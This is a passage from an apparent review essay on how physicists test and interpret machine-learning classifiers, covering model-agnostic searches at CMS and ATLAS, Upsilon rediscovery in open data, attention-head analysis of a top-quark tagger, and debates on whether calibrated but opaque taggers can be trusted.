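1 − (1 − 0.0019)⁷² = 0.13.

A result that would occur by chance once in about 530 tries at a single mass then occurs about once in eight searches.

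Mixed-sample classifiers can also create false signals, because they search many combinations of their inputs for anything more common near the guessed mass. If the training data contained a chance cluster of events, the classifier will select those events and produce a peak. Physicists prevent this by dividing the data into several parts and scoring each part with a classifier trained on the others. This works because a chance cluster in one part is unlikely to recur in the others, while a real particle appears in all of them.

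Amram and colleagues also point out that no test can be sensitive to every possible deviation from the background. Even a method described as model-independent depends on the choice of inputs and on assumptions about how a new particle would appear.

### Tests with and without a signal at CMS and ATLAS

The first CMS search of this kind, *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (CMS collaboration, 2024), looked for a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each producing a jet. The physicists used five methods, three of which train on mixed samples. The fourth learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary jets, and treats any jet it reconstructs badly as anomalous. The fifth, QUAK, uses simulated signals as a loose guide to what a new particle might look like.

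They first ran the whole search on two data sets that should contain no signal. One was simulated, and the other was a control sample of real events in which the two jets lie far apart along the beam direction, which is common for background but rare for the decay of a heavy particle. They found no significant excess in either data set with any method.

The simulated data set was only about a fifth the size of the real one, so a small bias in it could have gone unnoticed. A systematic error grows faster with the amount of data than random scatter does, so a 1σ bias in the simulated data would become about 2.3σ in the full data.

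Amram and colleagues report that ATLAS physicists ran larger and more numerous tests by using a generative model to produce many artificial data sets. They trained the model on a small random fraction of the real events in the search region, too small for a rare signal to leave much trace. The tests revealed a significant bias at low masses that the other checks had not fully shown. A remaining weakness is that a search method that itself uses a generative model may imitate this artificial background more easily than real background.

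The CMS physicists also planted signals of different sizes in the simulated data and repeated the search, including the training, each time. For two signals they examined closely, every method did better than an otherwise identical search that ignored the jets' internal structure, but worse than a search designed for that signal. The largest gain was for a particle that decays into two jets with six cores each. The best method reduced the amount of this signal needed for a 5σ discovery by a factor of 6.4.

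However, the methods made the search worse for some signals. When a 3 TeV particle decayed into one unusual jet and one ordinary one, the best expected limits were two to three times weaker than those of the simpler search. A test with only the six-core signal planted in the data would not have shown this.

The strongest excess in the real data was 2.9σ, at a mass of 2.3 TeV. A version of the same method with fewer inputs found a 2.2σ excess at the same mass, but this is weak support because the two versions share most of their information. Two of the other methods found nothing above 1.5σ. By the rough calculation above, an excess of 2.9σ somewhere in such a search is unsurprising.

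### Finding the top quark again

Planted signals test a method on simulated particles, but CMS physicists also wanted to test their methods on a real one. Vami (2026) writes in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that a method is "only convincing if it can find something known to be there".

The CMS collaboration chose the top quark as its test case in *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025). It trained a classifier on unlabelled, mixed samples of real jets. Fast-moving top quarks made up less than 1 per cent of the original sample but were the largest component of the selected events. The masses of the selected jets peaked near 175 GeV, from complete top-quark decays, and near 80 GeV, from jets that contained only the W boson. Vami gives a significance of more than 10σ but calls it naive. *Adversarially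 Learned Anomaly Detection on CMS Open Data* (2020) had already rediscovered the top quark in public data from 2012.

The test covered only part of the search. Top quarks usually come in pairs that do not share a single parent particle, so their combined mass has no peak. As Amram and colleagues point out, the physicists had to change both the training and the final fit. The result confirms that the classifier can pick out unusual jets in real data, but it does not show that the search would correctly measure a peak in the combined mass.

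### The Upsilon in public CMS data

The Upsilon does produce such a peak. It consists of a bottom quark and its antiquark, has three main forms with masses near 10 GeV, and sometimes decays into two muons of opposite charge. In *Isolating Unisolated Upsilons with Anomaly Detection in CMS Open Data* (2025), Gambhir, Mastandrea and colleagues looked for the Upsilon in collisions that CMS recorded in 2016 and later made public.

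The Upsilon is normally easy to see, with a significance of 28σ in these data. The physicists made it hard to find by keeping only muons surrounded by many other particles, which reduced the significance of the peak to 1.6σ. No published study had looked for the Upsilon among such muons.

They then used CATHODE, training generative models on muon pairs with masses of 5 to 9 GeV and 10.6 to 16 GeV and generating background events for the range in between. A second classifier, based on decision trees, learned to tell these from the real events. Its three inputs were the pair's transverse momentum and, for each muon, the distance by which its path misses the collision point. It did not receive the pair's mass.

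Selecting events with a threshold on the score raised the significance to 5.7σ. The physicists got more from the same classifier by weighting the events instead of accepting or rejecting them. Since the generated sample contains no signal, f₂ is zero and the classifier's odds are R = f₁ L + 1 − f₁, which gives

L = (R − 1 + f₁) / f₁.

For example, if the signal fraction is 0.1, an event with R = 1.4 has L = 5. Weighting each event by its estimated L raised the significance to 6.4σ.

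To check that the method had not created the peak, the physicists repeated the analysis on pairs of muons with the same charge. An Upsilon has no electric charge, so it cannot decay into such a pair, and other measurements rule out a doubly charged particle at this mass. The weighted analysis gave a significance of 1.6σ, and no threshold on the classifier's score or on a single input gave more than 2.4σ. A classifier trained on opposite-charge pairs also produced no peak when they applied it to same-charge pairs.

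The same-sign sample is a good but incomplete control, because roughly half of the opposite-sign background comes from collisions that produce a muon and an antimuon directly, and these have no same-sign counterpart. If the classifier distorted the mass distribution of only that half, the same-sign check would not detect the distortion.

Gambhir and colleagues also generated 1,000 artificial data sets without a signal and found that the significances followed the expected distribution up to at least 3σ. A thousand data sets are too few to test the distribution at 6σ, so the exact figure of 6.4σ depends on extrapolation. Still, the significance stayed above 5σ when they changed the curve fitted to the background or the width of the mass bins.

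The classifier's advantage over simpler methods was modest. A limit on one muon's distance from the collision point gave a significance of 4.1σ, and the best of 100 combinations of limits on momentum and distance gave 5.5σ. The physicists tried these combinations after the main analysis, when they already knew what the classifier selected, and did not correct for the number they tried. A person could have found most of the improvement with two limits, but might not have known which two to try.

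### The same particle with a pretrained model

EveNet is a foundation model for particle physics, meaning a large network that researchers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation model for particle collision data analysis*, trained it on 500 million simulated collisions. To test whether this training would carry over to real data, they used EveNet to look for the Upsilon in the same 2016 data, with the same mass window and nearly the same procedure.

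EveNet replaced the earlier generator of background events. It generated the momenta, directions and distances of both muons instead of three summary quantities, which made the task harder. The physicists adapted it with only 10,640 real events from the sidebands. As before, they then trained a decision-tree classifier to tell the generated events from 1,692 real ones in the signal window.

| Analysis | Significance of the Upsilon |
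|---|---|
| Mass distribution alone | 1.6σ |
| Gambhir and colleagues, weighted events | 6.4σ |
| EveNet without pretraining | 1.5σ |
| EveNet with pretraining | 7.6σ |

The generated muons did not have exactly the intended mass, so the physicists had to adjust their energies and momenta. The typical adjustment was 12 per cent for the pretrained version and 74 per cent for the version without pretraining, which may explain why the latter failed. Same-sign events again gave no significant peak.

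The two versions had the same design, so the difference between 1.5σ and 7.6σ is strong evidence that pretraining on simulation helped with a task on real data. The improvement over 6.4σ is harder to interpret, partly because the new classifier used five inputs, only two of which were among the original three. The quoted uncertainty of 0.4σ covers variation in the generated events and the training, but not the random scatter in the recorded collisions. Because both teams analysed the same collisions, the second result does not independently confirm the first.

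Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the model when simulation and data differ greatly. The Upsilon analysis is partly protected from such differences because the model adapts to real events and the final background estimate comes from the sidebands. Other uses of EveNet rely more on simulation.

### What physicists knew before they looked

Gambhir and colleagues placed their mass window around the known masses of the Upsilon and set its edges to avoid other known particles. They chose the three inputs partly because these worked well for the Upsilon and partly because some other sets created false peaks. In a search for an unknown particle, they would not have known its mass or which inputs worked well for it.

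This knowledge is unlikely to have turned a chance fluctuation into a 6.4σ peak. Taken at face value, the local p-value is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. Even if the physicists had tried 1,000 independent combinations of windows and inputs and kept the best, the probability of a chance peak this large would be about 8 × 10⁻⁸, still beyond the 5σ threshold. Correcting for multiple attempts does not account for a method that distorts the background in the same way every time, so the same-sign check matters more than the size of the significance.

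Knowing the answer matters more when judging whether the method would find other particles. As with the cosmology networks, success on an example that guided the choice of method is weaker evidence that the method will work on unfamiliar ones. The CMS search provides some evidence for this. When the physicists removed a signal from the simulated examples that guide QUAK, its sensitivity to that signal fell by about 30 per cent.

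Entrants in the LHC Olympics had some success with the first box, whose signal resembled the practice signal, but none with the third, whose signal did not. The third signal was also harder to find for other reasons, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole difference.

In one CMS example, the algorithm had less guidance. AXOL1TL, a network that helps decide within microseconds which collisions to keep, was trained on an unselected sample of ordinary collisions rather than on a particular signal. Vami reports that the J/ψ and the Z boson both stand out among the muon pairs it selected in 2024. But the physicists still knew to plot the mass of muon pairs, and these particles are far more common than anything physicists would hope to find in a new search.

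Amram and colleagues recommend testing a finished method on signals that nobody used to develop it, ideally chosen by outsiders and kept secret from the analysts. They concede that this may be difficult in a large collaboration. They also advise physicists with a fixed data set to hold back 20 to 50 per cent of it before they begin. If the method finds an excess in the rest, the physicists can work out what kind of particle would explain it and design a targeted search to run on the reserved data. A targeted search on the data that produced the excess would have no reliable p-value, because they would not have run it without the excess.

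Twenty per cent of the data is enough if the targeted search is twice as sensitive as the original for the same amount of data. Significance grows roughly as the square root of the amount of data, so the expected significance with 20 per cent would equal that of the original search with 80 per cent, since 2 × √(0.2 / 0.8) = 1. At the LHC, physicists can use new collisions instead, and a real particle at 2.3 TeV should appear there too.

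## Looking inside a top-quark tagger

Almost none of the tests in the earlier cases examine how a classifier computes its output. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) examined the components of a trained top tagger to find out which ones separate top jets from background and what physical quantities they compute. They used tools from research on language models, where this approach is called mechanistic interpretability. Most earlier studies had tried to explain taggers through their inputs.

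### Explaining a tagger through its inputs

Attribution methods give each input a share of the credit for a score. Some measure how much the score changes when an input changes slightly. Others, such as relevance propagation, work backwards from the score, dividing it among the units of each layer according to their contributions. SHAP, which gave a misleading ranking of galaxy properties in the cosmology study, is also an attribution method. Rai and Ganguly object that attribution shows which inputs matter but not how a network combines them. An attribution method could give a jet's most energetic particles the same credit in two taggers, even if one tagger used them to estimate the jet's mass and the other used them to count its cores.

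In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2020) looked for a few known quantities that could replace a network for identifying W bosons from images of jets. Physicists could then calibrate each quantity separately and check that it was not a simulation artefact. The network's area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.9531, meaning it ranked signal above background in 95.31 per cent of signal-background pairs. A classifier using six standard quantities reached 0.9504.

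To find out what the six quantities lacked, the researchers measured how often the two classifiers ranked a signal jet and a background jet in the same order, whether or not that order was right. They then searched 7,545 candidate quantities for the one that best matched the network's order on the pairs where the classifiers disagreed. Adding that quantity as a seventh input raised the AUC to 0.9528, which matched the network's AUC to within the uncertainty.

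Yet the network and the new classifier still ordered about 3 per cent of pairs differently. One of them must be right about each of these pairs, and because their AUCs are nearly equal, each is right about half the time. The network orders 4.7 per cent of all pairs wrongly, so the new classifier gets almost a third of those right. Equal performance is therefore weak evidence that two classifiers work in the same way. Many other candidates matched the network almost as well as the chosen one, so the network may not compute the seventh quantity.

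Budhraja, Singh and Singh (2026), in *Dissecting flavor tagging with graph neural networks*, a study from October 2026, measured how much of a network's output comes from one known quantity. They trained ParticleNet on Pythia jets to separate quark jets from gluon jets, a task in which the number of particles is among the most useful clues. The logarithm of a well-trained network's odds is a log-likelihood ratio, which they split into two terms:

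log-odds for a gluon = L_N + Δ.

L_N is the log-likelihood ratio for the number of particles alone, at a given jet momentum, and Δ covers everything else. Suppose a quark jet has a particle count that is twice as common in gluon jets. Then L_N = log 2 = 0.69, and the network classifies the jet correctly only if Δ is below −0.69. Among jets whose particle count was at least twice as common in the other type, the network classified 20 to 34 per cent correctly, and it did better at high momentum.

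The researchers then moved each jet's particles towards or away from the jet's axis, without changing their number or momenta. The network usually rated the wider version as more gluon-like. The effect was weakest for jets with many particles. Because the researchers changed the width themselves, this is evidence that the network uses width, not just that width and score are correlated. But they caution against drawing strong conclusions from differences between correctly and wrongly classified jets. In an artificial example with an ideal classifier, the two groups responded differently to the same change, although the classifier applied the same rule to both.

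### Sixteen attention heads

Rai and Ganguly studied a small version of the Particle Transformer, a widely used tagger. For each particle in a jet, the network keeps a list of 128 numbers. A component called an attention head updates each particle's list by mixing in information from the other particles. When the head updates particle i, the weight it gives to particle j is proportional to

exp(q_i · k_j / √d + U_ij),

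where q_i and k_j are vectors of length d that the head computes from the two lists. U_ij depends on the angle between the particles, their combined mass, how evenly they share their momentum, and the smaller of their transverse momenta multiplied by the angle. Different heads can therefore concentrate on different kinds of pair. The network has four layers with four heads each, followed by two blocks that combine all the particles to produce a score, and about 1.3 million adjustable parameters in total.

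Rai and Ganguly trained it on 200,000 jets, half of them from top quarks, generated with Pythia and a simplified detector simulation. Its AUC was 0.979, compared with about 0.985 for the full-size version. Four more networks with different random starting points gave almost the same result.

Legge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Attention Sparse In Particle Transformer?*, had already studied the attention weights in this kind of network. They argued that interpretability is needed to make sure a network has learned physical correlations and not quirks of a data set. But a large weight only shows where a head takes its information from, so Rai and Ganguly changed what the heads do to find out whether the score depends on that information.

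### Switching heads off

The network multiplies each head's output by a learned number before passing it on. Setting this number to zero switches the head off and leaves the rest of the network as it was. For each jet, Rai and Ganguly calculated

D = log(p_top / p_background),

where the two probabilities are the network's own. They then measured how far the average D for top jets fell when they switched off each head. Two heads stood out, L0H1 and L1H3 (the labels give the layer and the head, both counted from zero). Switching off either one lowered D by about 1.5, which divides the odds in favour of a top quark by about 4.5.

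They kept the six heads with the largest effects, which they call the circuit, and switched off the other ten. The AUC was then 0.953, or 97.3 per cent of the full network's. The table shows the AUC as they added the heads one at a time, in order of the transplant score explained below.

| Head added | Transplant score | AUC with all heads added so far |
|---|---|---|
| L0H1 | +4.25 | 0.868 |
| L3H3 | +0.71 | 0.892 |
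| L1H0 | −1.13 | 0.905 |
| L0H2 | −1.92 | 0.909 |
| L1H3 | −2.48 | 0.947 |
| L1H1 | −2.95 | 0.953 |

The figure of 97.3 per cent understates the loss, because random guessing already has an AUC of 0.5. The full network orders 2.1 per cent of pairs wrongly, and the circuit 4.7 per cent. For jets with many particles, the figures are 5.7 and 12.7 per cent. Some of the remaining performance may not come from the heads. Rai and Ganguly fitted a linear formula to the particles' lists before the first attention layer, and it reached an AUC of 0.918, higher than the network's AUC with only L0H1 switched on.

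They also compared the circuit with 200 random sets of six heads. The random sets had an average AUC of 0.869, and eight of them did at least as well as the circuit, which puts it at the 96th percentile. The circuit is clearly better than a typical set, as expected of heads chosen for their importance. But if 4 per cent of the 8,008 possible sets do at least as well, there are about 320 such sets, so the test does not show that the calculation takes place in these six heads in particular. A more demanding test would compare the circuit only with random sets that include both L0H1 and L1H3, about one in eight of all sets. Rai and Ganguly acknowledge that they did not test whether a smaller circuit would be enough.

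They concluded that some heads can stand in for one another, because switching off two heads in the same layer did less damage than the two separate effects added together. But the program may have switched off only one head in each pair. In all four same-layer pairs, the joint effect equals the effect of one head alone to within rounding, which would be a remarkable coincidence if both heads were off. For example, the sums they report imply that D fell by 1.51 without L0H1, by 0.73 without L0H2, and by 0.73 without both. The six-head test does not show this pattern, since every added head changed the AUC.

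### Transplanting a head's output

Switching a head off does not show what it contributes to the heads after it. Rai and Ganguly therefore transplanted outputs between runs, a method called path patching. They ran the network on an original jet and recorded one head's output. They then ran it on an altered version, in which the particles came from another jet, and replaced that head's output with the recorded one. The transplant score is

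(D_transplant − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered).

A score of 1 means the transplant restored D to its original value, and a score of 0 means it had no effect on D.

Rai and Ganguly call L0H1, which scored +4.25, the primary source of the information that separates the two classes, and L0H2 a secondary source. The three heads in the next layer had negative scores. They describe these heads as relays that work properly only when they receive the right signal from L0H1. L3H3, in the last layer, reads out the result. Rai and Ganguly also measured how much transplanting one head's output changed the output of later heads, and L0H1 had the largest influence.

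The size of these scores is misleading, however. The average D was 0.021 for the original jets and 0.089 for the altered ones, so the denominator was only −0.068. A score of 4.25 therefore means that the transplant changed the average D from 0.089 to

0.089 + 4.25 × (−0.068) = −0.20,

which overshoots the original value by a wide margin. The shift of 0.29 is also small compared with the difference between the classes, since D averages about +3.7 for top jets and −2.5 for background jets after the first of the two final blocks. An average can shift by this much without the network becoming any better at telling top jets from background. The signs of the scores stayed the same when Rai and Ganguly exchanged whole jets instead of particles, so the pattern is reproducible. But to show that L0H1 carries the information that separates the classes, they would need to check whether the transplant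 restores the right classification jet by jet.

The attention weights partly support the proposed roles. L0H1 gives more weight to close pairs of particles with a low combined mass, which are typical of ordinary radiation. L0H2, L1H0 and L1H3 give more weight to heavy pairs, such as those the two quarks from a W boson might produce. Rai and Ganguly describe L1H1 as favouring heavy pairs too, but its weights have a slight negative correlation with their measure of two-core structure, much like those of L0H1.

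### Two cores or three?

A top jet should have three cores, two of them from the W boson. Rai and Ganguly fitted linear probes to find out which structure the network represents. A linear probe estimates a known quantity by multiplying each of the network's internal numbers by a constant and adding the results, without changing the network. R² measures the quality of the estimate, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

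The quantities come from energy correlation functions. For two and three particles, these are

E₂ = Σ p_i p_j θ_ij

E₃ = Σ p_i p_j p_k θ_ij θ_ik θ_jk,

where p is transverse momentum, θ is the angle between two particles, and the sums run over all pairs or triples. In a jet with two narrow cores, any three particles include at least two from the same core. The angle between those two is small, so E₃ is small as well. With three cores, a triple can have one particle from each and all three angles can be large. In the same way, the four-particle function E₄ is small for a jet with three cores. C₂ and D₂ compare E₃ with E₂ to identify jets with two cores, while C₃ compares E₄ with E₃ to identify jets with three. N₃ also looks for three cores but uses only the smallest angles.

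| Quantity | Designed to identify | R² before the first attention layer | Highest R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₂ | Two cores | 0.670 | 0.945 |
| D₂ | Two cores | 0.639 | 0.845 |
| N₃ | Three cores | 0.374 | 0.804 |
| C₃ | Three cores | 0.303 | 0.672 |

The probes recovered the two-core quantities more accurately. Rai and Ganguly conclude that the network simplifies its task by mainly detecting the W boson. This is plausible because the W produces a heavy pair of cores, which is easier to find than the full arrangement of three.

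But a probe can recover information that the network doesn't use. Mass alone predicts D₂ with an R² of 0.59, so a probe could partly recover D₂ from a network that computed only the mass. To account for this, Rai and Ganguly removed the part of D₂ that mass could predict, and a probe still recovered the rest with an R² of 0.81. The network's numbers therefore contain information about D₂ beyond what mass provides, but this doesn't show that the score depends on that information. Rai and Ganguly did not repeat the check for C₂, C₃ or N₃.

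Other results are evidence against a simple preference for two cores. The two-core quantities were already easier to recover before the first attention layer. From there, R² rose by 0.21 to 0.28 for these quantities and by 0.37 to 0.43 for the three-core ones, which had more room to improve. In four of the six heads, attention also differed more between top jets and background for pairs in a three-core pattern than for pairs in a two-core one. Rai and Ganguly suggest that the heads use three-core structure to choose which particles to combine, but that mainly two-core information remains in the result. They could test this by removing the two-core information from the particles' lists and measuring how much worse the classification gets, then doing the same for the three-core information.

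A probe showed that the information needed to separate the classes was already present after the fourth layer. Fitted to the numbers after that layer, the probe reached an AUC of 0.977. When Rai and Ganguly applied the network's own final step to the same numbers, the AUC was 0.111. That value could be mistaken for a sign that the network had not yet begun to separate the classes, but an AUC far below 0.5 means that the order is mostly reversed, and reversing it again would give 0.889. The next block converted the information into a form that the final step could use.

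All these results come from a small network and a narrow range of momenta, and most come from only one of the five trained copies. Rai and Ganguly say that larger Particle Transformers may have more complex circuits. The simplified detector simulation is another limitation, since the ATLAS comparison of top taggers showed that an architecture can do well in a simplified simulation and badly in a detailed one.

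### A network that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Nobody can write down the ideal way to recognise a top jet, so it is hard to judge whether a tagger has learned the right physics. Planetary orbits provide a clearer test of whether a network that predicts accurately has learned the expected physics, because physicists know the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict where planets will be next, rather than to separate signal from background as a classifier does.

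The network was a transformer with 109 million parameters, and the training data covered 10 million simulated solar systems. For new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the network had organised what it learned around this law, it should have needed only a few examples to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on 1 per cent of the forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

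They then trained it on forces in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that described its predictions. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law, so the task was possible.

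Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the further training destroyed what the network had learned. When they left the network unchanged and fitted a linear probe to it, the probe's estimates on unfamiliar systems had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After further training of the whole network, the correlation was 0.05. They attribute the drop to narrow training data, in which every star had the same mass. This may explain the failure on our own solar system, but Vafa and colleagues' larger set of forces included stars of many masses.

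Further training can also make a network look better than it was before the test. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova badly, and their probes found almost no trace of the gas's internal energy. After further training of the whole network, the correlation with the true energy was 0.71, because the network had learned the quantity during the test.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the original failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. In a simpler version of the problem, Liu's team supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the predictions more stable. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

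| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With two positions as input, the network's internal numbers closely matched Newton's forces. With 100, they matched the parameters of an ellipse, the shape Kepler used to describe orbits before Newton explained them. The network given 100 positions also made better predictions. This was because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise, so better predictions do not necessarily come from the more fundamental law.

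These results also make the correlation of 0.91 harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues recovered the force with an R² of about 0.9 even from the network that seemed to rely on ellipses. For given masses, the force depends only on distance, so a probe may find it in any network that represents distance well. Vafa and colleagues had pointed out that when a probe can recover several descriptions of the same system, it cannot show which one the network uses. But their own method shows how a network behaves after further training, which may differ from how it made its original predictions.

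### What internal study adds to tests of behaviour

Physicists can use internal studies to decide where to look for errors. Budhraja and colleagues found that much of their tagger's performance comes from the number of particles, and they note that the usefulness of this number varies considerably between models of hadron formation. Physicists could therefore compare the particle count in data and simulation before checking other inputs. Similarly, if L0H1 really is the most important head in Rai and Ganguly's tagger, physicists could compare its output on Pythia and Herwig jets, or on real and simulated jets in a control sample. From an overall efficiency alone, they could learn that a tagger behaves differently on real jets, but not which part of it is responsible.

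Interventions provide stronger evidence than probes because they can show that an explanation is wrong. If widening a jet had left the score unchanged, Budhraja and colleagues could have ruled out width as an influence. A successful probe is less conclusive. For example, Kharuk's successfully adapted network still held information that distinguished simulation from substitute data, but this did not indicate a fault.

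But none of these studies of jet taggers tested the network on real events, and their methods cannot replace such a test. If Rai and Ganguly's tagger relied partly on an artefact of Pythia, six heads could still recover 97.3 per cent of its AUC on Pythia jets, because the artefact would help both the six-head circuit and the full network.

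## Whether trust requires knowing how a classifier decides

Physicists have to test a tagger on real events even if they have studied its components. It is less clear whether they also need to study the components once they have done those tests. ATLAS used two methods to measure the efficiency of its quark/gluon tagger, and neither requires knowing what the transformer computes.

Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, argue that interpretability is crucial for trust because it helps scientists make sure that a model relies on meaningful patterns rather than artefacts. The LHCb contest gives this view some support. A physicist who discovered that a network was recognising control decays would have had good reason to distrust its small KS distance. But physicists could also have found this fault from the network's behaviour alone, by comparing its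 scores on simulated signal and simulated control decays.

A model can also be unreliable even when there is a plausible explanation of how it decides. Cosmologists found that their single-galaxy networks relied mainly on orbital speed and stellar mass, which they had a physical reason to expect. The networks still gave wrong answers on galaxies from another simulation code.

### Interpretability and explainability

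Physicists often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, but *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) gives them separate meanings. Interpretability is the ability to understand, at least approximately, how a model gets from its inputs to its output. It concerns the model's structure and requires no knowledge of the subject. Explainability is the ability to connect that understanding with what scientists already know about the subject.

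A model can have the first property without the second. For example, astronomers use a short formula, with parameters fitted to simulations, to describe how dark matter is distributed around a galaxy. They know how each parameter changes the curve, but they cannot explain why the curve has that shape. Under these definitions, a model cannot have the second property without the first, because a scientist has to identify some part or behaviour of a model before relating it to physics.

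Gambhir and colleagues hold that no scientific application can do without both properties, and that explainability is almost always necessary. They conclude more mildly that neither is always necessary. One of their arguments uses a look-up table of the correct answers for every training example. The table scores perfectly on those examples but has no answer for any other, so a good score alone does not make a model useful. This is a weak argument for looking inside a classifier, though, because a test on new events would immediately show that the table fails.

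### Leaving a calibrated tagger opaque

Grosso and colleagues are more permissive, holding that physicists do not need to know why a tagger accepted a particular jet once they have calibrated the tagger on data, tested how it depends on systematic effects and confirmed its efficiency over the relevant range. For example, physicists can correct for an efficiency of 0.4 if they know that 40 of every 100 signal events pass, even if they do not know what distinguishes those 40 from the other 60.

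The two positions are closer than they look. Gambhir and colleagues agree that a tagger needs little interpretability, but they want physicists to be able to state when, how and why it works. They count tests with different noise levels, or in extreme conditions, as ways of explaining a model. Grosso and colleagues require many of the same tests before they would accept an opaque tagger. The two groups still differ over whether physicists need to know why a tagger works. The ATLAS comparison showed that ParticleNet is more sensitive than the energy flow network to the model of showering and hadron formation. Physicists can include that sensitivity in their uncertainty without knowing which of ParticleNet's calculations causes it.

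Grosso and colleagues ask for more when a classifier controls what happens next in an experiment. A trigger selects within microseconds which collisions to keep, and the rest are lost, so no later calibration can recover them. Physicists should understand the trigger's overall strategy well enough to know what kinds of event it discards, though they do not have to explain each decision.

Explanations carry a risk of their own, which is confirmation bias. If SHAP ranks a tagger's inputs in the order a physicist expected, the result shows only that the tagger is consistent with those expectations, and they may be wrong. An unexpected ranking is harder to handle. Gambhir and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches gravitational data for a formula and returns

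V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³,

where V is the potential energy of two masses M and m at a distance r, and G and α are constants. The first term is Newton's. A physicist who knew only Newton's theory could blame the program for preferring the wrong kind of formula, lose trust in the model, or conclude that Newton's theory is incomplete. General relativity does add a term of this form for an orbiting body, so the last reaction could have been the right one. Someone who decides after seeing the formula may choose whichever reaction is most convenient. Gambhir and colleagues therefore recommend deciding in advance what each possible result would change, much as in a blind analysis. If no result would change anything, they doubt that the study is worth doing.

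### Instruments that people trusted before they understood them

The philosophers Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that people can establish that a method is reliable without understanding how it works. They compare learned methods with microscopes, an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking. In one of Hacking's arguments, technicians draw a large grid with labelled squares, shrink it photographically to make a tiny metal grid, and look at the result through a microscope. If they see the grid they drew, they have reason to trust the microscope, even if they don't know the optics behind it. Astronomers use planted gravitational-wave signals in much the same way.

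The comparison is less convincing for a network with hundreds of inputs. The classifiers in the LHCb contest could treat control decays differently because they were test cases, which a microscope does not do with a test grid.

Doboszewski and Elder apply their argument to the Event Horizon Telescope, a group of radio telescopes around the world that together produce images of black holes. The telescopes sample only a small part of the information in a full image. Many different images fit the data, and an algorithm has to fill the gaps. The analysis is also slow. Astronomers published an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 from their 2018 observations only in 2024, and planned extensions will produce far more data. Networks could speed up the work, and the two philosophers propose four conditions for trusting them:

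- The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
- Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
- They test the method in a domain that other methods have already explored.
- In a new domain, the results agree with those of independent methods.

For repeated observations of a familiar black hole at a familiar resolution, they consider the first three conditions sufficient.

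In a search for asteroids in the Hubble Space Telescope's archive, about 11,000 volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, which astronomers used to train a network. The network found 2,487 more candidates, of which the astronomers confirmed 1,701. They did not need to know how the network recognised a trail, because they could examine each candidate themselves. Particle physicists cannot check a tagger this way, because nobody can tell which process produced a single real collision. They can check it only on whole samples, so their choice of control sample matters more.

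A transparent method can be less trustworthy than an opaque one. The PRIMO algorithm learned common patterns from 30,720 simulated images of black holes and used them to make an image of M87's black hole about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO is not a deep network, and researchers can follow how it works fairly well. But the extra detail depends on how coarse and fine structures go together in the simulations, and no independent observation can yet confirm it. Doboszewski and Elder therefore do not consider conclusions from the extra detail reliable.

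Astronomers are more worried about the simulations used to train the networks than about the networks themselves. For the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy, none of the standard simulations satisfied all 11 constraints from observations. Six less conventional ones did at first, but each failed at least one constraint when researchers ran it for longer. Astronomers could not tell whether the fault lay in the physics, the numerical methods or one of the measurements. Any network that learns from these simulations may learn their errors, and studying the network would not reveal what is wrong with the simulations.

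Doboszewski and Elder also discuss the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection to explaining a network after it has been trained. A simple model that imitates a network shows one way the network might work, but the network may actually work differently. For example, the seven-quantity classifier for W-boson images performed as well as its network but did not always give the same results. Rudin recommends models that people can understand from the start, at least for important decisions about people. A defendant may have a right to know why an algorithm rated them likely to reoffend, but this reason for transparency does not apply to jets or black holes.

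The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes not knowing how a network learns from not knowing what it has learned. Doboszewski and Elder treat the single-galaxy networks as an example of the latter, because the networks learned something from one code that failed on another, and cosmologists could not establish what it was. A network might even rely on a quantity that physicists have no name for. A linear probe would not identify such a quantity, because a researcher must choose in advance what the probe estimates. A search through thousands of known quantities could at best find one that behaves similarly.

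### What a control sample leaves unchecked

Physicists can test a classifier only where they have an answer to compare its output with. Grosso and colleagues point out that even a control sample of real events rests on assumptions about what it contains, for example that no signal has leaked into it.

Calibration in too few variables can also hide an error. Suppose a tagger accepts 50 per cent of real jets with few particles and 70 per cent of those with many, while the simulation gives 60 per cent for both. If the control sample contains equal numbers of each, the average efficiency is 60 per cent in data and in simulation, and the scale factor is 1. But if 80 per cent of the signal jets have few particles, the true signal efficiency is

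0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.54.

Physicists who use 0.60 will underestimate the signal by 10 per cent, although the calibration looked perfect.

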